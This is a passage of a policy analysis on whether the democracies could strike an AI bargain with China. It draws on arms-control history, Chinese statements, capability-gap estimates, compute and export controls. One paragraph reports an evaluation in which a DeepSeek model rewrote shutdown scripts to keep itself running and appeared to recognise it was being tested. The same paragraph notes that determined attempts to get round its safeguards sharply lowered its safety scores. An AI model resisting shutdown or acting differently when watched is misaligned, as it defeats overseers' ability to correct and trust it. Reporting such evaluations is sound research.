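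President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them in 2019, and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. This gave Iran some leverage but did not restore the deal. When talks resumed under President Joe Biden, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and Biden's officials said they could not give one. In June 2025, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

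Most of Iran's internal records remain closed, so outsiders cannot tell how much its leaders trusted the 2015 offer. They accepted it, which suggests that a weaker state may take a doubtful promise if it expects quick benefits and can resume its programme later.

### What the successful deals had in common

The following table compares the six cases.

| Case | The stronger side's advantage | Who had to act first | What the weaker side could fall back on | Result |
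|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | A larger economy and shipbuilding programme | Both at the same time | A strong fleet close to home | Treaty lasted until 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A nuclear monopoly | Soviet Union | Its army and its own bomb project | Soviet Union refused |
| NATO's offer, 1979–87 | A larger economy, and new missiles from 1983 | Both at the same time | A large nuclear arsenal | Treaty lasted until 2019 |
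| Reykjavik, 1986 | Technology and wealth | Both would disarm, and the United States would share defences later | A large nuclear arsenal | No deal |
| Libya, 2003–11 | Overwhelming military and economic power | Libya | Very little | NATO helped to overthrow the government |
| Iran, 2015–18 | Overwhelming military and economic power | Iran | The ability to enrich again | United States withdrew |

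In the two most durable deals, made in 1922 and 1987, each side destroyed ships or missiles that already existed or were nearly complete while the other did the same, and neither depended much on what the other would provide years later. In the other cases, the stronger side offered a continuing benefit that it could later withhold, such as atomic energy, missile defence or freedom from sanctions. The weaker side refused two of these offers. In the two cases where it accepted, it had given up much of its programme by the time the stronger side turned against it. The later offer to China would also be a continuing benefit that the democracies could withhold.

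Inspection mattered less than one might expect. The Washington treaty worked for years without inspectors, because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Iran accepted intrusive inspections, but inspectors could verify only Iran's compliance and could not tell whether the next American president would keep the deal. If the coalition wants inspections to reassure Beijing, some will have to take place in American data centres.

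The weaker side also got better terms when it could still do harm or hold out. Japan could threaten to continue building warships, and it kept an advantage near its own coast. The Soviet Union had missiles that NATO wanted removed. Libya had nothing comparable by 2011. But bargaining power does not guarantee a deal. The Soviet Union refused offers in 1946 and 1986, and in Iran's case bargaining power did not protect the agreement once it was made.

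None of these cases shows the entente strategy working as planned, with a state first gaining a decisive lead and then reaching a durable bargain with a major rival. The United States came closest to such a lead in 1946, but Stalin refused its offer. Its advantage over Libya was decisive, but Libya was a small country with no hope of competing.

### What six cases cannot prove

These are well-known cases chosen for their relevance to a particular question, so counting successes and failures among them proves very little. They also differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. Under both the Washington and INF treaties, both sides acted at once, but the weaker side also had a leader who wanted to escape an arms race he could not afford. If those leaders were the reason the treaties succeeded, even a better-designed offer might fail with a different leader.

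The same history can support opposite policies. In a foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's collection, the historian Ernest May writes that people in the 1920s saw the Washington Conference as proof that bold risks could bring disarmament, but treated it as wishful thinking after Japan resumed its expansion in the 1930s. In the debate over the Baruch Plan, sceptics cited the naval treaties to argue for strict enforcement. The Soviet Union gave such enforcement as one of its reasons for objecting to the plan.

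AI also differs from warships and missiles, mostly in ways that make the bargain harder. A navy needs years to replace a scrapped battleship, but a company that deletes an AI model could keep a copy on a few storage drives, so deleting models would be a weak concession. Giving up chips or data centres would be closer to scrapping ships, since they are expensive, large and slow to replace.

Because models can be copied, there would also be less warning of a broken promise. Baruch estimated that a country that seized a nuclear plant might need 12 months to produce a bomb, and the Iran deal's negotiators aimed for about a year's warning too. A government with a hidden copy of a banned model and enough chips could be running it within a day. But a weaker state that had stolen or copied a good model might keep some bargaining power even after falling behind in research.

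American leaders in the earlier cases could also expect their advantage to shrink or become very expensive to maintain, which made a bargain attractive to them. Bush and Conant expected the atomic lead to last a few years, and Harding doubted that Congress would pay for his fleet. An AI lead might instead compound, which would give the coalition less reason to trade it away.

The difference in timescale may be the biggest problem with copying NATO's approach. NATO gave Moscow about four years' notice before deploying its missiles, and the treaty took another four. If a coalition with a two-year lead in AI waited that long, it could lose the lead several years before it got an answer.

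## What Chinese statements and conduct reveal about intentions

Outsiders have no records of how China's leaders discuss AI in private. Historians do have such records for the Soviet Union, and can compare what its diplomats told the United Nations in 1946 with what Stalin told Molotov. Those studying China's intentions on AI have to work from speeches, laws, budgets and the conduct of Chinese companies, and most of this evidence fits more than one account of what Beijing wants.

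China may be willing to accept mutual limits, or it may be determined to race. Many specialists favour a third reading, that Beijing mainly wants to spread useful AI through its economy and isn't trying very hard to build superintelligence.

### How to read the evidence

A statement is evidence of a government's intentions only if a government with other intentions would have been less likely to make it. A China that wanted limits would call for safe AI, but one that planned to race might do so too, to look responsible or to encourage the Americans to slow down. Actions are better evidence when a government with other intentions would find them harder to take. Letting foreign inspectors into the largest data centres, for example, would be a far more serious problem for a government hiding a crash programme than for one with nothing to hide.

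Even a decision that hurts Chinese AI companies can leave Beijing's intentions unclear. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, the China specialist Kyle Chan notes that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to favour Chinese chipmakers. This hurt Chinese AI companies, which are short of compute. A government that expected superintelligence within two years and wanted to build it first would probably have bought every chip it could. But a government preparing for a long race might have limited imports to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off. The decision is therefore good evidence that China is not sprinting to superintelligence, but little evidence of whether it would accept limits on AI.

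What companies and cities say and do reveals little about the central leadership's intentions. A company that announces a plan to build AGI may be trying to impress investors, and a city that pays for an AGI institute may want jobs and prestige.

Some Chinese conduct is a response to American policy. Chinese developers have become very good at getting strong results from few chips. They might have pursued this efficiency anyway, or export controls may have forced them to.

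### Official statements on safety and control

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for keeping AI under human control, but also asserts every country's equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive blocs that hold others back. Later Chinese documents repeat these positions, which suggests that Beijing might consider limits that applied equally to everyone but would reject any that made an American lead permanent.

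In July 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety consultancy Concordia AI, found the plan's safety proposals detailed but said it was unclear how they would be carried out. China also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation but gave few details.

The World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai a year later, just before the July 2026 conference, according to *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua. Xi told the conference that AI was like a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Beijing had followed through on its proposal, but training and weather warnings would win China friends and customers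 whatever it intended to do about superintelligence.

Chinese law has moved more slowly. In October 2025, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article commits the state to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring and safety oversight. It creates no new legal duties. In November 2026, the news site ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency had promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. A law that could stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model would be a stronger signal.

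The most surprising statement appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Qiushi repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter web version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests that the editors stood by it.

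*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

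The rest of the essay gives less reason to expect early limits. Qing Yuan does not propose slowing AI development and wants industry to have room to experiment within firm safety limits. The essay blames repeated export controls by "individual countries" for damaging trust between the major powers and making it hard to cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessment. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be realistic when trust is low, but it would leave limits on frontier AI until near the end of the process.

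Two months earlier, in September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had also published an essay on AI risk, listing six categories of danger. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes the essay. Chen began with political security. He feared that hostile forces would use fake audio and video to stir up the public, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more domestic technology, but did not suggest slower development.

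Lee concludes that Americans argue about safety and speed, while Chinese officials argue about control and speed. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times opinion column, similarly argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Concerns about control and safety overlap, because a Party that insists on control has its own reasons to dislike an AI that nobody can control. But *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, also means security, so two delegations could agree to keep AI safe and understand that agreement differently.

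According to Lee, the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator favour control, while the planning agency and the industry ministry favour speed. The people most worried about losing control of advanced AI have much less power than either group, but they do have some official standing. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In March 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen, the chair of a new group on AI safety standards, proposed that countries explore recognising each other's safety evaluations. Inspectors would need something of this kind to enforce an agreement, and a government that intended to cheat would have less reason to develop it.

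### What Chinese companies do about safety

DeepSeek took a risk by commissioning an outside evaluation that it could not veto. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek did not review or revise the findings and that the two sides agreed payment in advance. The model had fewer dangerous capabilities than the leading models and was a good deal safer than the previous version, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under determined attempts to get round its safeguards. It also rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of relevant cases when tested without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown results because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

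A company that cared only about speed would have had little reason to do this. Still, embarrassing results harm a company much less than a delayed model does, and DeepSeek did not have to promise to delay anything.

Most Chinese releases come with no published safety results. Anthropic's count of 3 out of 13 laboratories covered practice up to 2025, and Anthropic competes with the companies it counted. It also said that none of them had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a newer count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 models, and only nine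 of those had results available by launch.

These counts cover only what companies publish, and Chinese companies do some testing in private. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, found high risks when it tested Chinese models but anonymised most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A count that goes back to 2021 also includes many models that were probably too weak to need such tests.

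Even so, the lack of published results is some evidence of Beijing's priorities. Chinese regulators already require companies to label synthetic media, register algorithms and pass security assessments, and could also require them to publish tests for dangerous capabilities. Lee thinks Chinese developers worry more about breaking rules on politically sensitive content than about future catastrophes, because a violation could ruin their business now. The companies may also be improving first at what regulators and customers notice first. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that, in early 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

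### The army, chips and the "AI+" programme

Chinese military writers call their plan for AI "intelligentization". It became a formal objective in the 2019 defence white paper, and Anthropic says military strategists see it as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces. The People's Liberation Army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Lee finds little sign that anyone argues for restraint in the army's public doctrine.

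The military evidence is a poor guide to whether China would accept limits, because armed forces everywhere want better weapons. Transformer reports that the US Defense Department's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. A government could also give up superintelligence and keep its drone swarms, which need far less capable AI. The evidence is more relevant to the scope of a deal, because Beijing would probably resist one that covered every military use.

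China's spending on chips is harder to explain as a reaction to American controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 industrial strategy and its national chip fund years before those controls, and has since put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. But Beijing also made these plans before large language models existed, when it wanted chips for phones, cars and weapons. The plans show that Beijing has long wanted to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The controls have made that goal more urgent and more reasonable, whatever China intends to do with advanced AI.

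In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued "AI+", its main policy for putting AI to use. According to Lee, the policy aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new intelligent devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Anthropic treats the programme as part of the competition because it thinks a country with slightly weaker AI could still gain the advantage by spreading it faster. China is certainly racing in that sense, but it is much less clear that it is racing to build superintelligence.

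### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that China's AI strategy puts long-term economic development first. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

Transformer collects much of the evidence for this view. The AI+ plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China's planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed economies without giving one country permanent control. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but only to say that China will explore ways of developing it. The government has made no concerted move to pool computing power in one project, as a serious state-led effort would require. Company budgets are also small. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2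 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The budgets are weaker evidence than they look. Chan himself attributes China's approach partly to export controls and a shortage of money, so Chinese companies might spend far more if they could.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the main case against this reading. It argues that the Party wants both frontier research and wide use, and expects each to support the other. Wide use brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research keeps China from depending on foreigners. The paper cites the national AI plan of 2017, Xi's 2018 call for scientists to explore the unknown frontiers of AI, and his instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage". It also notes that Beijing's city government backed an institute for AGI in 2020 and adopted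 measures in 2023 that pooled computing power and promised new routes to AGI, and that Anhui province offered subsidies to winners of an AGI competition with over 300 teams.

Much of this evidence is open to interpretation. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and that may be all it means in the 2017 plan. The Jamestown Foundation acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and finds only "AGI-adjacent" capabilities in the AI+ plan. The local programmes do name AGI, but provinces often compete for prestige and central funding, which may explain why they use the term. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, so he is not working on the project that worries Washington.

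Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, takes a position between the two. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, she describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not yet convinced that it will change everything. She thinks the Five-Year Plan's reference to AGI can no longer be explained by the ambiguity of the term, because the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. She also reports that Zheng Nanning, a professor who studies AGI, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi.

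Many of the scientists Qian cites expect human-level AI to require robots that learn by acting in the physical world. This would be slower than the software-only approach that American companies favour, but it suits China, which has many factories and few advanced chips. If the scientists are right, an agreement that capped only the largest training runs could leave China largely free to pursue its preferred approach.

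Chinese companies are becoming more ambitious, whatever their government wants. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that they are pursuing AI that can improve itself to try to close the gap with the Americans. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Qian finds Chinese organizations doing similar work without mentioning recursive self-improvement, the American term for AI that builds better AI. The developer MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days.

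Qian doesn't think the companies are hiding anything, because automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about AGI. But if companies automate programming, a government that only wants AI to be widely used could end up with the ingredients for superintelligence.

The evidence for the third reading is stronger for the central government than for the companies. That reading implies that Beijing could give up superintelligence without losing much, as long as a deal left the AI+ programme alone. But Beijing might also see little reason to admit inspectors to prevent something it didn't expect soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the danger of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The Qiushi essay may mean that this judgement is changing,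 or only that different authors disagree.

Even if China has other priorities now, it might not keep them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser whom Qian quotes, was relieved that Beijing did not seem convinced about AGI, but feared "dangerous outcomes" if it changed its mind late. A very visible American lead might prompt that change.

### What experts say when asked

Nobody appears to have surveyed the Chinese officials who would decide whether to accept limits, and they would be unlikely to answer frankly. For *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Thompson (2026) spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen experts on China and AI, read the primary sources they sent, and published the most interesting answers. He chose this small sample himself, and several of the people he quotes work at American institutions. The interviews therefore show how specialists disagree about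 China, but don't measure Chinese opinion.

Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. He said Americans ask whether each new result means AGI is close, while China's leaders have not assumed in advance that it is. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who described himself as an outlier, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He notes that DeepSeek and another developer, Moonshot, both name AGI as a goal. Thompson adds that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building AGI.

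The two are mostly talking about different people, and both could be right. Chorzempa also says Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and use the solutions later. If so, an American slowdown would also slow the Chinese companies, as in Gan's model, where the rival gradually runs out of things to copy. And if they ever took the lead, they would have done little safety work of their own.

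Chinese scientists also disagree in public about AI risk. In 2024, Brakel listed Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, and Xue Lan, who chaired the state's expert committee on AI governance, among those warning that reckless development could threaten humanity. He placed Zhu Songchun and the science minister, Yin Hejun, on the other side. The Economist had identified both as leading opponents of restraint. That June, Xi had sent Yao a letter praising his work, which Brakel took as a hopeful sign. But two years later, Lee found that the people who worry about frontier risks had little institutional power.

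An AI race can continue even among people who dislike it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his programming within a year. Liu wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also said he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He speaks only for himself, but his post shows that an American strategy of securing a lasting lead can motivate the people it is meant to outpace.

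### Facts that would separate the readings

Much of the evidence each camp cites would exist under all three readings. The table below gives a rough judgement of how likely each item would be under each reading. China has already done the first four but not the last three.

| Fact | China would accept limits | China is determined to race | China mainly wants wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official warnings about losing control of AI | Likely | Fairly likely | Fairly likely |
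| State money for domestic chips | Likely | Very likely | Likely |
| Military use of AI | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| Limits on imports of advanced chips | Possible | Unlikely in a sprint, possible in a long race | Possible |
| A national project that takes over most advanced chips | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| A law that stops dangerous training runs, including those of state laboratories | Likely | Unlikely | Possible |
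| Foreign inspections of large data centres, if the United States accepts them too | Likely | Very unlikely | Possible |

A large Chinese national AI project would be hard to hide, as Katzke and Futerman argued about an American one, so the apparent absence of such a project is some evidence that Chinese leaders don't intend to pursue one. That evidence is weaker if they are waiting until they have enough chips.

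Simple arithmetic shows how much an official should learn from each kind of evidence. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is willing to accept limits, and for simplicity assumes that China is either willing or determined. The odds that it is willing are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If a willing China is one and a half times as likely as a determined one to publish a warning like Qiushi's, the official should multiply the odds by 1.5 after seeing such a warning. This gives odds of 0.64, or a probability of about 39%, just below the threshold of about 40% at which the earlier worked example favoured an early agreement.

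If Beijing then published four more such warnings, treating all five as independent would raise the official's estimate to 76%. That would be a mistake if all five repeated the same Party line, because together they would be little more evidence than one. A single inspection might be stronger evidence than all five warnings. If a willing China were ten times as likely as an unwilling one to allow it, the original 30% would rise to about 81%.

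Some of the most useful evidence, such as whether Beijing would open its data centres under an agreement, cannot appear until Washington offers one.

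## Is the lead large enough to bargain with

The later offer depends on the coalition having a lead that Beijing can see and that lasts through a negotiation. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about three to eight months behind the best American ones, well short of the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic wants. The gap in compute is much wider and may give the coalition more to bargain with.

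### How far behind Chinese models are

To measure the gap in months, researchers score a Chinese model on a set of tests, find the first American model that did as well, and count the time between them. The result depends heavily on which tests they use.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, assumes that each model has a capability θ and each test question a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model therefore has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of many models on many benchmarks, or standard tests.

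Using this method, CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some whose questions are not public. On one of these, PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, the same models scored 97% and 100%. Models may have seen public questions during training, and a test on which every strong model scores close to 100% can't show which is stronger.

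*How far behind are open models?* finds a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Many estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. They are still useful because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The gap is wider in hacking and other cyber skills, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

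*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day and shrinks when the next strong open-weight model comes out. The lag at launch therefore slightly understates how far behind the Chinese side is.

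Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. But it doubles every 3.9 months for open models, so the gap would close if both trends continued.

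Researchers can disagree about how far behind a single model is. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model, which Zhipu released in June, to be level with an American model from the previous December. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used another Artificial Analysis index and found GLM-5.2 level with a more recent model, which made the lag 3.4 months.

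| Source | What it measures | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on private benchmarks | about 8 |
| Barry | Best open-weight model, cyber skills only | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 |
| Mozilla | Length of task that models can complete | about 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Average for open-weight models in 2026 | 4 |
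| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on an Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | about 3 |

The higher figures deserve more weight, because developers find it harder to prepare for private tests. But even these don't reach 12 months.

Estimates in percentages make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, reported a gap of about 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A few points can represent a lot of progress when models are close to the top of a scale, so it is hard to tell from these figures how long China would need to catch up.

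The gap can also change within weeks. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to the Korean newspaper report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). New American models probably explain much of the change, though Artificial Analysis also occasionally revises the index's tests.

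### What Beijing can see

Public tests leave out models that companies keep private. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model scored 80% on PortBench in CAISI's tests, compared with 42% for GLM-5.2. The American lead could therefore be longer than public tests show. But Anthropic also reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, so comparisons of open-weight models may make China look further behind than it is.

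A lead gives democracies little bargaining power if China can't see it. Chinese officials who read China Daily or DeepSeek's own results could reasonably conclude that their companies have almost caught up, and see no need for a deal.

The coalition could correct them by showing what its best models can do, and the obvious choice would be cyber skills. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Mythos Preview has already made an impression in China, where a cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared it to a Gatling gun facing swords. But Fearon's work on war suggests that a demonstration also helps the other side prepare.

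Washington's own measurements may become less dependable. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI had no permanent leader. Its previous leader, Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days.

### The gap in computing power

In May 2026, Anthropic said American models were "at least several months ahead" but admitted that such estimates were uncertain. It was more confident about compute, citing an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans. The analysis found that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

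That is a ratio of 25 to 1, rising to 50 to 1, but it compares only two companies' yearly output. It leaves out other Chinese chips, the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, and the American chips that Chinese companies own or rent. Anthropic also cites a study of the compute available to each country, in which the United States has about 11 times as much as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens its controls. Parrack's estimate is similar, at nine times.

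The American companies also have far more money to spend on chips. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about $11 billion a year from AI, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

If the United States has nine times the compute, a lead of three to eight months looks small. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, while Chinese developers have become good at getting more out of less compute, and they also copy. Anthropic expects compute to matter more as AI models take over AI research, because the side with more chips can run more experiments. That may happen, but the compute advantage hasn't yet produced a long lead. yaroslavvb finds that the lag of the best open-weight models peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Proponents of export controls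 can fairly reply that China might have caught up completely without the controls.

### How the lead leaks

Smuggling is the simplest way around the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. Stewart notes that this gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. At $80,000 to $150,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought roughly 21,000 to 40,000 servers. Separately, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

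Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were not designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought they could prevent purchases of a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and be hard to hide. The known cases involve far fewer than a million chips, but investigators have presumably not found them all.

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. This is legal because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A coalition that controlled such data centres could cut off access in a crisis, but the companies would keep any models they had already trained.

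Distillation lets a company copy a model's abilities without repeating the research behind them. A report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms help supply training data to Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak cyber results lend some support to the accusation but do not prove it.

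Distillation also creates a problem for the later offer. Amodei suggested renting powerful models to Chinese users, but those users could train their own models on the answers. An American company could limit this by refusing some requests and watching for suspicious accounts, but its lead would shrink faster the more freely it shared the benefits.

### American export policy

The US government has repeatedly changed its policy on which chips China may buy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world, partly to stop Chinese companies from buying through third countries. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. It also blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip built to comply with earlier controls, but allowed them a few months later. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200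 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case the following month, and the Chinese government then limited imports.

Congress has generally wanted stricter rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the controls to remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation, and the White House science office published a memo about it.

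In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee was still recommending penalties for illicit extraction, "durable rules" and more work with allies. But pressure on Chinese developers seems to be growing. A week later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

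These reversals make the lead harder to bargain with. A Chinese negotiator cannot know whether the next administration will tighten the controls or sell better chips, and may prefer to wait.

### Whether the coalition holds together

No country makes advanced AI chips alone, so the United States needs its allies to keep the compute gap wide.

| Step | Main companies outside China | Where they are based |
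|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research | Japan, United States |

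The allies have kept the most important control. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands also restricted some less advanced equipment after months of American pressure. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to its export control list in June 2025. South Korea has relied more on American rules, which since December 2024 have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China even when foreign companies make it.

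The controls are weakest on less advanced equipment. Chinese factories can use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to make fairly advanced chips, though slowly and with more defects. In May 2026, Anthropic was still asking governments to close gaps in the controls on DUV machines and their maintenance. Allied companies earn a lot from selling and servicing these machines, and their governments would bear much of the cost of ending that business.

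China can also punish allies one at a time. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run out of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order within weeks.

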